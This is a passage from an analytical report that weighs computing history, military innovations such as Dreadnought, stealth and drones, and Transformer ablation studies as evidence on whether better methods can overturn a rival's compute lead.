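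None of this put another country ahead of the United States. ASCI White, the fastest American computer of 2000, had a peak speed of about 12 trillion operations a second. MTOPS are only roughly comparable with that figure, but ASCI White was probably more than a hundred times as fast as the best clusters in GAO's report. China did briefly have the world's fastest computer when Tianhe-1A topped the TOP500 ranking in November 2010. Its builders achieved this by buying thousands of American chips from Intel and Nvidia, and current US chip controls are meant to prevent such bulk purchases.

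### RSA-129 and the 40-quadrillion-year estimate

RSA encryption is secure only if nobody can find the two prime numbers whose product forms the public key. In 1977 *Scientific American* published a message encrypted with a 129-digit number, later called RSA-129. Ronald Rivest, one of RSA's inventors, estimated that factoring a number about that size would take 40 quadrillion years.

The message went undecoded for 17 years. *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage*, by Atkins, Graff and colleagues, takes its title from the decoded text. About 600 volunteers with 1,600 machines did most of the work in eight months, using a method called the quadratic sieve. The computation took roughly 5,000 MIPS-years. One MIPS-year is the work a computer does in a year at a million instructions per second.

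The popular account credits mathematics and faster computers together, but how much each contributed depends heavily on the starting estimate. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman published a second one in 1978, in *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-Key Cryptosystems*. For the fastest factoring method they knew, the number of steps for a number n was about

exp(√(ln n × ln ln n))

For 129 digits this gives 6 × 10¹⁷ steps, which would take 19,000 years at the assumed speed of a million steps a second. The estimate had therefore dropped by a factor of about two trillion within months, without any change in hardware.

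The volunteers did 5,000 MIPS-years of work in two-thirds of a year, equivalent to one computer running at 7,500 million instructions a second. Their hardware was therefore about 7,500 times as fast as the computer assumed in 1978.

| Starting estimate | Total speedup | Share from hardware | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 quadrillion years (1977) | 6 × 10¹⁶ | 7,500 | 8 × 10¹² |
| 19,000 years (1978) | 29,000 | 7,500 | about 4 |

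The remainder covers better algorithms and any errors in the estimate. The fourfold figure is rough, because a step is not the same as an instruction and the formula omits constant factors. Still, most of the speedup over the best method of 1978 came from using many computers. The algorithmic gain is enormous only when measured against the 1977 figure, which was already out of date when the 1978 paper appeared.

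Algorithms did keep improving. Two years later, Lenstra, Cowie and colleagues (1996, *Factorization of RSA-130*) used a newer method, the number field sieve, to factor a number one digit longer in a fraction of the computer time.

No rival had a compute lead in this case. The volunteers disproved a forecast, and RSA users could respond by choosing longer keys. The RSA-129 team warned that 512-bit keys, then in common use, were vulnerable to any organization with a few million dollars and a few months to spare (quoted in Shostack + Friends Blog, *Moore's Law is a Factor in This*, 2009).

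### Classical replies to quantum-advantage claims

Quantum advantage means that a quantum computer has done something no ordinary, or classical, computer could do in a reasonable time. The size of a claimed lead is therefore an estimate that depends on the best classical algorithm known at the time.

Google made the most famous claim of a quantum advantage in October 2019. In *Quantum Supremacy Using a Programmable Superconducting Processor*, Arute, Arya and colleagues reported running random operations on a chip with 53 qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits. The chip produced a million samples of output in 200 seconds. The team estimated that a leading supercomputer would need 10,000 years, about 1.6 billion times as long.

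IBM researchers replied the same month that a supercomputer could do the task in two and a half days by storing intermediate results on disk, though they did not run the calculation. In November 2021 Pan, Chen and Zhang did it in about 15 hours on 512 graphics processors (*Solving the Sampling Problem of the Sycamore Quantum Circuits*). They represented the circuit as a tensor network, a web of small tables of numbers, and found an order for combining the tables that required little computation. They also exploited the noise in Google's chip. Only about 0.2% of the chip's signal survived, so a classical program could skip most of the calculation and still match the chip. In 2024 Zhao, Zhong and colleagues beat the chip's time with 1,432 graphics processors (*Leapfrogging Sycamore*).

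In *Evidence for the Utility of Quantum Computing Before Fault Tolerance*, a 2023 IBM experiment, Kim, Eddins and colleagues simulated a magnetic material with 127 qubits. They didn't claim a formal advantage, but they said that the largest circuits were beyond exact classical calculation and that standard approximations broke down. Twelve days after publication, Tindall, Fishman and colleagues posted more accurate results from a classical simulation whose tensor network matched the chip's wiring. Two days later, Begušić and Chan reproduced the experiment's results on a single laptop core, faster than the quantum hardware had run.

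Two other claims involved different kinds of machine. The Canadian company Xanadu announced in 2022 that its optical processor had taken 36 microseconds to produce a sample that would take a supercomputer 9,000 years. A year later, Oh, Liu and colleagues posted a classical method that exploited the processor's loss of light, and their evidence suggests that its results were closer to the ideal than the experiment's. D-Wave, which builds special-purpose quantum machines, published a simulation of magnetic materials in *Science* in March 2025. Two groups posted classical results for parts of it that month, but D-Wave disputes that they matched the whole experiment.

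| Claim | Estimated classical time | Time until a classical match |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2019 | 10,000 years | 2 years for the task, under 5 years to beat the chip's speed |
| Xanadu, 2022 | 9,000 years | 1 year |
| IBM, 2023 | None given | 2 weeks |
| Google's Willow chip, December 2024 | 10²⁵ years | Unmatched in late 2025 |
| D-Wave, March 2025 | Nearly a million years | Partial and disputed, a year after the preprint |
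| Zuchongzhi 3.0 (China), March 2025 | 6.4 billion years | Unmatched in late 2025 |
| Google's Quantum Echoes, October 2025 | 3.2 years | Unmatched in late 2025 |

The early record is a good reason to distrust any estimate of what a rival's machines cannot do, but it would be a mistake to assume that the newest claims will fail at the same rate. For random circuits, the classical computation required rises very steeply with the number of qubits and operations, and the chips improved faster than the tensor-network methods, so the algorithms that matched the 2019 chip could not match its successors. Quantum Echoes is a different case because, in late 2025, critics had had only weeks to work on it.

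Google stayed at the front of the field after losing the 2019 comparison. Its opponents were researchers testing its claim, and none of them went on to build rival quantum computers.

### AlexNet and Google's 16,000 cores

The 2012 image classifier AlexNet is the closest case to a small team beating a compute-rich company. Google's *Building High-Level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, June 2012) describes training a network on 16,000 processor cores for three days. The network learned from 10 million unlabeled images taken from YouTube videos and became famous for recognizing cats.

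A few months later, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton of the University of Toronto won the ImageNet competition with AlexNet. The correct label was missing from its top five predictions for 15.3% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. They had trained it on two Nvidia gaming cards for five to six days.

Unlike Toronto's team, Google's wanted to see what a network could learn without labels. But both teams also tested their methods on a version of ImageNet with about 10,000 categories. Google's network classified 19.2% of the images correctly and Toronto's classified 32.6% correctly, although the test conditions may not have been identical.

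Comparing 16,000 cores with two cards greatly exaggerates Google's lead, because a graphics card does far more arithmetic than a processor core. In *Deep Learning with COTS HPC Systems* (2013), Coates, Huval and colleagues trained a network as large as Google's in a couple of days on three machines with twelve graphics cards in total. By that measure, Google's hardware lead on this task was closer to tenfold than to several thousandfold. Part of AlexNet's success therefore came from a better choice of hardware, which Google could copy by buying graphics cards.

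Google bought the Toronto team's new company, DNNresearch, in March 2013, about five months after the competition. In 2014 a Google team won ImageNet with an error rate of 6.7%, using a much deeper network of the same general type. Google had plenty of compute, and the method worked even better with more of it.

The Toronto team's lead over Google lasted only five months, but an analyst in early 2012 would have been wrong to give a university team no chance of beating Google. If the Toronto researchers had refused to sell, Google could still have read their paper, but it would not have gained their experience, which may have been worth more.

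### Anton and AlphaFold

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes, which biologists had wanted to predict for half a century. D. E. Shaw Research, a private laboratory, built a series of supercomputers called Anton that simulate the movement of every atom. Shaw, Grossman and colleagues reported in 2014 that Anton 2 ran a standard simulation 180 times as fast as any general-purpose computer.

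With the first Anton, the laboratory had simulated the folding of 12 small proteins (Lindorff-Larsen, Piana and colleagues, *How Fast-Folding Proteins Fold*, 2011). Larger proteins were harder. Raval, Piana and colleagues (2012) took rough models of 24 proteins and simulated each for at least 100 microseconds, more than 100 times longer than earlier attempts to refine such models. Most of the models drifted away from the true shape. The researchers concluded that the main limit was the accuracy of the simulation's physics equations, so running the same simulations on a faster machine would mostly have produced the same errors sooner.

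Google DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict a protein's final shape from known protein structures and the sequences of related proteins, instead of simulating how it folds. In a blind test in 2020, its typical error in placing a protein's backbone was about 1 angstrom, roughly the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly Accurate Protein Structure Prediction with AlphaFold*, report training it on 128 cores of Google's TPU chips for about 11 days.

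AlphaFold overtook Anton at predicting protein shapes. The gap can't be expressed as a compute-equivalent gain, because more simulation of the same kind would not have closed it. AlphaFold did not replace Anton for studying how proteins move or how drugs attach to them, and D. E. Shaw Research went on to build Anton 3.

The winner, DeepMind, belonged to one of the world's largest owners of compute, and it relied on protein structures that laboratories had measured over decades. A university group led by David Baker came close to AlphaFold's accuracy within months, working partly from DeepMind's public description of the method.

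### Machine-learned weather forecasts

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs what many meteorologists regard as the best global forecasting model. It divides the atmosphere into small cells and solves the equations of physics for each one on a supercomputer. In 2022 Ryan Keisler, working alone, trained a neural network on one graphics processor in less than a week. At coarse resolution, its forecasts were comparable to those of the American and European models on some standard measures (*Forecasting Global Weather with Graph Neural Networks*).

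Huawei and Google DeepMind, which had far more compute, soon went further. In 2023, their models, Pangu-Weather and GraphCast, both beat ECMWF's main physics model on standard scores. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues report in *Learning Skillful Medium-Range Global Weather Forecasting* that GraphCast did better than the ECMWF model on 90% of 1,380 measures. GraphCast produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one TPU, while the physics model takes about an hour or more on a supercomputer.

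The saving applies to inference, after the compute-heavy work is done. GraphCast trained on 39 years of weather data that ECMWF had reconstructed by combining observations with its physics model, and each new forecast started from ECMWF's estimate of the current atmosphere. Without the centre's supercomputer, the new models would have had little training data and no initial conditions for their forecasts.

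ECMWF began testing its own learned model in 2023 and put it into regular operation alongside the physics model in February 2025. The centre reported that the learned model was up to 20% better on some measures and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. The physics model still had a finer grid, with cells about 9 kilometers across instead of 28. ECMWF lost its lead on many forecast scores for a year or two, but the companies that overtook it could outspend it, and it remained the main supplier of the data they used.

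### Overtaken machines and overtaken competitors

A better method outperformed a bigger machine, at least on some tasks, in five of these cases: clusters, AlexNet, AlphaFold, weather forecasting and the first quantum claims. No competitor with less compute took the lead and kept it in any of them, though AlexNet's Toronto team led for about five months.

The first count almost certainly overstates how often a better method beats a bigger machine, because people rarely write histories of low-compute methods that failed to beat a supercomputer. This section includes the Soviet case because it is a known failure.

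The selection of cases should favor upsets among competitors, since a small laboratory that permanently displaced a giant would be more famous than any of these seven. The absence of such a case is therefore somewhat informative. But only Soviet computing, the export controls and AlexNet really test the question. RSA-129 had no leader to displace, the challengers to the quantum claims were not trying to lead, and the winners in protein structure and weather were rich in compute. Even if the three remaining cases were a random sample, finding no permanent displacement among them would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate as high as 63%.

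Successes that were kept secret would also be missing. IBM's cryptographers knew by 1974 about differential cryptanalysis, a code-breaking technique that academic researchers published only around 1990. IBM was a large company working with the US government, but a weaker competitor might also keep such a technique secret.

The cases are therefore more useful for showing where shortcuts fail than for estimating how often they overturn a compute advantage. The table applies the three conditions to each case.

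| Case | Gain held at frontier scale | Gain exceeded the lead | Leader could not adopt it in time | Machine overtaken | Competitor overtaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet algorithms | On some priority tasks | No | Not for published methods | No | No |
| Export controls and clusters | Only for work that splits easily | Passed the legal threshold, not the best US machines | No, US companies sold the technology | On some tasks | No |
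| RSA-129 | Yes | No rival's lead to exceed | Does not apply | No, a forecast failed | No competitor |
| Quantum claims | For early experiments, not for larger random circuits | Yes, for early experiments | Does not apply, the leaders built better chips | Early ones | No |
| AlexNet | Yes | Yes | No, Google bought the team | Yes | For about five months |
| AlphaFold | Yes, for predicting shapes | Yes, more simulation would not have matched it | No, DeepMind published the method | For predicting shapes | Not by a compute-poor rival |
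| Weather forecasts | Yes, on many scores | Yes, for inference | No, ECMWF built its own version | On many scores | Not by a compute-poor rival |

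## Military cases in which a new technology met a stronger rival

Unlike most of the computing cases, wars and arms races have two sides that both want to win and a fairly clear record of which one did. But a country with the better weapon can still lose because of bad generalship or a lack of allies, so military cases are better evidence of how rivals respond to a new technology than of how much advantage the technology gave.

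### Ten revolutions in about 650 years

In *Cavalry to Computer* (1994), the best-known count of major changes in warfare, the American defense analyst Andrew Krepinevich identified as many as ten "military revolutions" since the fourteenth century. He defined a revolution as a combination of new technology with new ways of fighting and organizing that makes armed forces far more effective, often by a factor of ten or more.

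The table lists all ten. The last column is a rough judgment, based mostly on Krepinevich's account.

| Revolution | Approximate period | Who gained early | Did a poorer side gain on a richer one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infantry | 1300s | Flanders, England | Yes |
| Artillery | 1400s | France, Spain | No, cannon were expensive |
| Sail and shot | 1500s–1600s | Navies with gun-carrying sailing ships | Unclear |
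| Fortress | 1500s | Defenders who could afford new walls | No |
| Gunpowder | 1550s–1630s | The Dutch, Sweden | Arguably |
| Napoleonic | 1790s–1815 | France | Yes, against a coalition |
| Land warfare | Mid-1800s onward | Armies with railroads and rifled guns | No |
| Naval | 1840s–1906 | France, then Britain | Briefly |
| Interwar | 1918–1945 | Germany, Japan | Yes |
| Nuclear | 1945–1960 | United States, then the Soviet Union | Partly |

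Krepinevich counts ten military revolutions in about 650 years, or one every 65 years, which is a rate of 1.5% a year. Since Napoleon the rate has been closer to 2.5%. But his examples of smaller powers gaining on larger ones come only from the infantry, Napoleonic and interwar revolutions. Counting only those three lowers the rate to about 0.5% a year, and Flanders, Napoleonic France, Germany and Japan all eventually lost to richer opponents.

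Japan's war against the United States is the closest match to facing a rival with a tenfold compute lead. Japan built a first-rate naval air force with a gross national product less than 20% of America's, and perhaps closer to 10%. Its run of victories lasted six months, from Pearl Harbor to the Battle of Midway.

These rates depend heavily on what counts as a revolution. In 2021, the historian Williamson Murray counted five, which would halve the overall figure. He and MacGregor Knox had earlier separated revolutions that remake whole societies from smaller changes confined to armed forces, according to the Modern War Institute's *On the Precipice of a New Era of Warfare*. Kievit and Metz complained in 1995 that writers had defined and described revolutions without offering a comprehensive theory. Without one, we can't say whether artillery and the fortresses built to resist it are one case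 or two.

A list of revolutions also leaves out new weapons that changed little. In 1944 Germany fielded the first long-range ballistic missile and one of the first jet fighters, but it surrendered the following May. The chance that a given new weapon will help the weaker side is therefore probably much lower than the list suggests, though no one has compiled all such failures. The yearly rate also covers every rivalry in Europe and beyond, so the chance for one particular pair of rivals must be lower still.

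The list may nevertheless understate the danger of a short lead. Krepinevich finds that no country kept a monopoly on a new way of fighting for long in the past two centuries, because any major power that could afford the technology soon had it. But Hundley, in *Past Revolutions, Future Transformations*, a study for the research organization RAND, emphasizes that the first nation to exploit such a revolution gains an advantage. Germany's enemies adopted its methods of armored warfare within a few years, but Germany had already used them to conquer France in six weeks in 1940.

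According to Krepinevich, the British and French armored forces in 1940 were about equal to the German ones in size and quality, and both sides had modern aircraft and radios. But the Germans had worked out how to use tanks, aircraft and radios together.

### Who can use a new weapon

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, explains such differences with his adoption capacity theory. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), he argues that two factors determine how fast a military innovation spreads and who benefits. The first is financial cost, which depends on the price of the hardware and on whether civilian industry already makes the underlying technology. The second is the difficulty of organizational change, which is high if a military has to change what it regards as its main task or if a powerful group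 of officers would lose status.

An expensive innovation that fits existing habits should favor rich countries. A weaker country has its best chance with a cheap but disruptive one, because officers in a leading military find it hard to argue for reorganizing a force that is already winning. Britain invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but its navy had the world's best battleships and at first saw carriers mainly as a source of spotter planes for them. The Japanese and American navies turned the carrier into a mobile airfield.

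Analysts can't easily measure in advance how hard it will be for an organization to adopt a new technology. Horowitz used the age of terrorist groups to estimate how easily they could adopt suicide bombing, but in an exchange on H-Diplo, the security researchers Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli objected that size would be a better measure. The theory is more useful for deciding what to check than for predicting a winner.

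Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that copying has become much harder as weapons have become more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. A country needs laboratories, precise machine tools and experienced workers before it can make much use of stolen designs. In one of their examples, Soviet spies learned how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them.

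Whoever copies a technology also needs tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by doing the work and cannot fully write down. Even the original maker can lose this knowledge. When the United States tried to make more of a material used in its own nuclear warheads, the specialists had retired and few records existed. Recovering the process took ten years and more than $90 million.

Gilli and Gilli study followers who copy leaders. Their argument implies that leaders can copy followers more easily, since a leader usually has the industry and experience that a follower's invention requires, and so complexity protects the stronger side more than the weaker one.

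Stephen Biddle, another political scientist, puts less weight on equipment. In *Military Power* (2004), he argues that modern firepower is devastating against troops in the open but much less so against troops who disperse, take cover and coordinate their movements with supporting fire. He had tested a version of this idea in 1996 by simulating a tank battle from the 1991 Gulf War in which the Americans destroyed an Iraqi force almost without loss. When he corrected the Iraqis' mistakes in the simulation, American losses rose sharply, even though the Americans kept all their better equipment.

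If Biddle is right, a one-sided victory is weak evidence for the power of the weapon that seemed to cause it, because the loser may just have been bad at avoiding fire.

The three conditions for a shortcut change slightly when applied to weapons. The weapon must work in large-scale fighting, its effect must exceed the rival's advantage in numbers or industry, and the rival must be unable to copy *or counter* it in time. Countermeasures matter because a navy that cannot build a good submarine may still be able to sink one.

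### HMS Dreadnought

In 1906 Britain had the world's largest fleet of battleships, and it made all of them obsolete by commissioning HMS *Dreadnought*. According to Gilli and Gilli, the ship had the firepower of two to three older battleships and was faster and better armored. Britain had the most to lose from the change because it had the most old battleships. A review of *The Kaiser's Battlefleet*, Aidan Dodson's history of German warships, describes the launch as largely resetting the naval arms race.

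Germany copied the design in only three to five years, though it had little more than a decade of experience in building warships. It could have moved sooner, since German shipyards knew of the all-big-gun idea by 1903, but they kept developing obsolete designs until late 1905. This was partly because Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the naval program, feared that costlier ships would break up his political support.

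German industry then produced 6-inch armor plate about as effective as 8-inch plate from a British manufacturer, and fire-control equipment at least as accurate as Britain's. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, the two fleets had nearly the same hit rate, 2.45% for the British and 2.3% for the Germans.

*Dreadnought* wiped out much of Britain's lead in ships, but not its lead in shipyards or money. In 1909, when rumors of secret German shipbuilding suggested that Germany might match Britain in modern capital ships within three years, Parliament paid for eight more. At Jutland in 1916, Britain had 28 dreadnoughts to Germany's 16. The design worked at scale and both sides could use it, so the side that could build more ships stayed ahead.

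### Torpedo boats and submarines

In the 1880s a group of French naval thinkers, the Jeune École, hoped to defeat Britain's battleships with small, cheap boats carrying torpedoes. The torpedo was a real threat, but Britain countered it with quick-firing guns and a new class of ship, the torpedo-boat destroyer. According to the Navy General Board website, Admiral Fisher, who created the *Dreadnought*, reputedly also favored arming battleships with heavy guns of a single caliber because they could then fight from farther away, where torpedo boats were less dangerous.

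No fleet of torpedo boats ever took control of the sea from a fleet of battleships, though individual boats sometimes sank battleships. In June 1918, for example, an Italian motorboat sank the Austro-Hungarian dreadnought *Szent István*.

Submarines came closer to defeating a stronger navy. Krepinevich notes that France made much of the early progress on submarines, but Germany used them most effectively in the First World War. In September 1914 one German submarine sank three old British cruisers in about an hour and a half. No submarine sank a dreadnought during the war, though fear of torpedoes made British admirals much more cautious.

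German submarines had their greatest success when they avoided the British fleet and attacked merchant ships, sinking more than 800,000 tons in April 1917 alone. Britain depended on imported food, so this could have decided the war. Losses fell after the British, later with American help, began escorting merchant ships in convoys.

The United States, the richest power in the Second World War, made the most effective use of the submarine. It adopted Germany's method of attacking commerce, and its submarines sank more than half of the Japanese merchant tonnage lost. Under Horowitz's theory, the submarine should instead have favored weaker powers, because it cost much less than a battleship and disrupted the way navies worked.

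### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and its monopoly lasted four years, until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. American intelligence had expected the monopoly to last longer. A CIA estimate dated three weeks after the Soviet test still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb, although an American weather plane had already collected radioactive debris from the explosion.

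Spies had supplied the Soviet Union with the design of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet device was a close copy. Soviet engineers still had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium in a country the war had devastated. Gilli and Gilli's argument about complexity would suggest a longer delay. The delay may have been shorter because a nuclear program had one overriding goal, for which a government could concentrate its best people and accept almost any cost.

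The bomb may have offset the Soviet Union's larger army in Europe, but there is no good way to tell whether it prevented an invasion. It did not let the United States dictate terms. Starting in 1948, while only the United States had the bomb, the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin for almost a year.

Nuclear weapons later became the most effective equalizer on Krepinevich's list. He points out that they were comparatively cheap, and that the Soviet Union built a nuclear force to rival America's with a much smaller economy, though it could not sustain the competition indefinitely. A much poorer country can also deter an attack with a few warheads that are likely to survive one, as North Korea has tried to do since its first nuclear test in 2006.

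That result comes from the enormous damage each nuclear bomb can do, and few other technologies are as destructive. North Korea's bombs may have made an invasion too dangerous to attempt, but they have not made it the stronger military power.

### Stealth

In 1962 Pyotr Ufimtsev, a physicist in Moscow, published a method for calculating how radar waves scatter from the edges of an object. Soviet officials apparently saw no military value in it. The US Air Force translated the work in 1971, and four years later Denys Overholser, a mathematician at the aircraft maker Lockheed, used it in a program that predicted how visible a shape would be to radar.

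Ben Rich, who ran Lockheed's advanced projects division, writes in his memoir *Skunk Works* (1994) that the F-117 is faceted because the computers of the time could handle only flat surfaces. The B-2 bomber, whose designers had more computing power, is curved.

Building the F-117 took more than the radar calculation. As Gilli and Gilli describe, its shape was so unstable that it could fly only with software making constant adjustments, and that software drew on more than twenty years of work on computer-assisted flight. Manufacturing also had to be precise, because three screw heads standing less than an eighth of an inch above the surface could make the aircraft detectable by radar.

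The Soviet Union had the theory first but lagged in the computers and electronics needed to use it. A lack of interest probably mattered too, since Soviet planners relied on ground-based air defenses and had less reason to look for a way through such defenses.

In 1991 F-117 stealth aircraft bombed Baghdad, which had dense air defenses, without a loss. Eight years later Serbian forces shot one down with a missile system from the 1960s. The loss showed that a skilled defender could sometimes counter stealth, although stealth remained useful.

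China has tried for decades to copy American stealth technology. Gilli and Gilli report that it obtained the F-117 that crashed in Serbia, and that its hackers took some fifty terabytes of data, including designs of American stealth fighters. China began work on its own stealth fighter, the J-20, in the late 1990s and commissioned it in 2017, twelve years after the American F-22. In 2019 Gilli and Gilli still judged the J-20 inferior, especially in its engines, although China had spent about $22 billion developing engines from 2010 to 2015.

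The political scientist Robert Farley objected that China trailed the United States in stealth but led every other country, a point the Gillis took up in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019). The objection has become stronger, because copying proved slow and expensive but possible. By the mid-2020s China had built more J-20s than the 187 F-22s that the US Air Force put into service, and in December 2024 it flew two designs more advanced than the J-20.

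Stealth comes closest of the five cases to meeting all three conditions. It worked in war, it largely defeated expensive air defenses, and rivals needed well over a decade to copy it. But it benefited the country that was already richer, and that country had taken the key equations from its weaker rival.

### Cheap drones

In a 2019 interview with Franz-Stefan Gady, *Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority*, Mauro Gilli argued that drones were vulnerable to simple countermeasures and needed communications and other support that most countries lacked. Drones had seemed to offer weaker countries an air force at a small fraction of the usual price, but Gilli said that the debate over drone warfare had "almost completely faded away".

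The debate returned a year later, when Azerbaijan defeated Armenia in Nagorno-Karabakh and released many videos of drones destroying tanks. *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) used that war and the wars in Libya and Syria to test three popular claims: that drones favor the attacker, reduce the gap between strong and weak, and eliminate close combat. The study found no support for any of them.

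Armenia lost about a third of its tanks in the 2020 Nagorno-Karabakh war. But Azerbaijan was the stronger side, and it had Turkish drones, electronic warfare units and apparently Turkish commanders. Armenian troops often moved in the open by day, even after the danger was obvious. The war's most important battle, for the city of Shusha, was fought in fog that kept the drones away. About 400 Azerbaijani special forces marched for five days to reach the city and took it in street fighting. Armenia should have turned to cheap drones according to the theory, but it had few and resorted to ballistic missiles.

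Four of the five researchers repeated their warning in *Air Defense and the Limits of Drone Technology* in July 2022, five months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The early fighting supported that warning. Ukraine's Turkish-made Bayraktar drones destroyed many vehicles in the first weeks, but Ukraine largely withdrew the drones from the front once Russia had organized its air defenses.

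Their study covered only large drones that weigh more than 600 kilograms and stay in the air for many hours. Ukraine's most important drones turned out to be small, often built from commercial parts for a few hundred dollars. In early 2025 Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated that such drones accounted for 60–70% of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. Few skeptics expected anything on that scale in 2022.

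The two analysts also estimated that 60–80% of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets. ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, an interview with Horowitz and the journalist Shashank Joshi, claims a hit rate above 80% for Ukraine's low-cost precision systems. The figures may refer to different systems or count attempts differently. Even at the lower success rate, Ukraine can use several drones against one tank and spend far less than the tank cost.

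Ukraine's results so far suggest a separate verdict on each of the three claims:

- **Drones have not favored the attacker.** They make it dangerous to gather troops or vehicles anywhere near the front, which has slowed both armies.
- **They have reduced the gap between strong and weak.** Drones helped Ukraine hold its lines when it was short of artillery shells. At sea, a country with almost no navy used drone boats and missiles to sink or damage about a third of Russia's Black Sea Fleet and drive most of the rest from its main base in Crimea.
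- **Close combat continues.** Infantry still has to take and hold ground, although drones kill many soldiers before they reach it.

Calcara and colleagues were therefore right about the drones they studied but too confident about the balance between stronger and weaker sides. Their conclusion that drones alone could not overcome a disadvantage in conventional forces remains defensible, because Ukraine also had Western weapons, intelligence and money, and drones have not enabled it to expel the Russian army. Biddle likewise argued in 2023 that losses in Ukraine resembled those of earlier wars, but he wrote before small drones had become the main cause of death at the front.

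Ukraine's advantage in small drones did not last. In 2024 Russia began using large numbers of drones guided by a thin optical cable, which radio jamming cannot stop, and Ukraine had to copy them. In September 2025 Russia launched more than 800 long-range drones and decoys in one night. By November Russia was using aerial drones with growing intensity, and they were the main threat to Ukrainian soldiers moving near the front, according to *Ukraine’s drone war is also being waged on the ground* (2025). Ukrainian units had begun using remote-controlled ground vehicles to deliver supplies and evacuate the wounded.

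Lurgo (2026) compares Nagorno-Karabakh with the Houthi movement's attacks from Yemen and concludes that weaker actors' gains shrink quickly once great powers control supply chains, tighten regulation and speed up their own innovation. But the Houthis' gains may not have shrunk quickly. They began attacking ships in the Red Sea in late 2023, and two years later many shipping companies were still sending vessels around Africa, despite American and British air strikes.

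### From weapons to software

The closest parallel with AI is that a new technology can devalue what the leader has already built. *Dreadnought* devalued Britain's old battleships but left its shipyards as useful as before. A new architecture could similarly make a leading laboratory's existing models obsolete, but the laboratory would keep its chips and could train new models on them. The parallel would not hold if the new method needed different hardware, since the leader would then have invested in the wrong chips.

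Copying is much faster in AI than in military hardware. Germany needed at least three years to match a battleship, and China needed about twenty to field a stealth fighter. Programmers can often reproduce a published algorithm within weeks, and anyone who has a model's parameters can copy them in hours. Dotterrer's *You Can't Stockpile AI* starts from the view that a few laboratories can no longer hoard most of the field's key ideas. If that is right, followers will trail the leader more closely than they do in fighter aircraft, but they will find it harder to keep their own breakthroughs from the leader.

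Tacit knowledge slows copying in AI too, though probably less than in jet engines. A short description can convey a new algorithm, but running tens of thousands of chips together for months takes experience that is harder to write down. Horowitz thought in 2018 that commercial development could spread AI rapidly around the world, or that the cost of computing could exclude all but the wealthiest companies and countries and "help the rich get richer".

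A more basic difference is that weapons can destroy things. A submarine only has to make battleships or merchant ships too risky to use, so it does not need to be a better battleship. In the five cases, no poorer country gained lasting superiority, but submarines, nuclear weapons and drones all let a weaker side deny something important to a stronger one. A small laboratory can cut into its rival's profits by giving away a similar model, but it cannot destroy the rival's best model or make it work less well.

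An analyst who counts every military case in which a weaker side blunted a stronger side's advantage will probably overestimate how often compute advantages are overturned in AI. Military history is a better guide for a defense ministry worried that a poorer adversary will put AI into cheap weapons, because such an adversary can do serious damage without reaching the frontier of AI.

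## Controlled tests of which AI design changes keep their gains at scale

AI researchers can isolate the effect of a new method by training two models that differ only in that method, whereas it is rarely clear how much of a victory in a war or market came from the winner's technology. Such tests are the best evidence on whether a gain holds at frontier scale and whether it exceeds the rival's compute lead, the first two conditions for overturning that lead.

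The simplest test is an ablation, in which researchers remove one component of a model, or replace it with an older version, and retrain the model. They then compare its loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, with the original's. If the altered model needs 1.5 times as much compute to reach the original loss, the component has a compute-equivalent gain of 1.5.

An ablation usually covers only one model size. To find out whether a gain grows or fades with scale, researchers run a scaling experiment: they train models of several sizes with each method and plot loss against compute. Few organizations can afford to do this with models close to frontier size, so in most published experiments, researchers train small models and extrapolate to larger ones.

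### Proposed improvements to the Transformer

By 2021 researchers had proposed many improvements to the Transformer, but developers had adopted few of them. To find out why, Fedus, Narang and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, rebuilt dozens of the proposals in one codebase and tested them in models of about 220 million parameters. Most made no meaningful difference. Those that helped were mostly minor changes, made the model larger or slower, or had been developed in the codebase the team was using. This suggests that many reported gains depended on details of the original implementation.

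The team deliberately used the same training settings for every proposal, which may have put some at a disadvantage. Still, large developers later adopted several of the changes that did well in the test. Meta's Llama 3 uses two of them, SwiGLU and RMSNorm, and DeepSeek-V3 uses a version of a third, mixture-of-experts layers.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues at Tencent (2026) repeated the exercise with newer proposals and larger models in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*. They tested 19 changes at 1.2 billion parameters and scored the models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. Only two changes beat the standard design after they corrected for the number of comparisons. One then failed to train at 3 billion parameters. The other, Softpick, raised the average score from 48.3% to 49.2%.

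Measuring only loss would have understated some of the failures. One change made the loss only 2.4% worse but lowered the average score by 16 percentage points. Most of the compute-equivalent gains in this section are based on loss, so they may not carry over to useful tasks.

These two studies show how often a change survives a fair test at one or two sizes, but the ranking of designs can also change with size. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani et al., 2022) compared ten architectures and found that the best one at a small scale was not always the best at a larger one.

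### Small gains that do not multiply

Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify which innovations produced the rise in training efficiency since 2012. They began with ablations on a 3.6-million-parameter Transformer, which is tiny by current standards.

| Older version | Newer version | What the component does | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization after each layer | Normalization before each layer | Keeps internal signals in a stable range | 1.87 |
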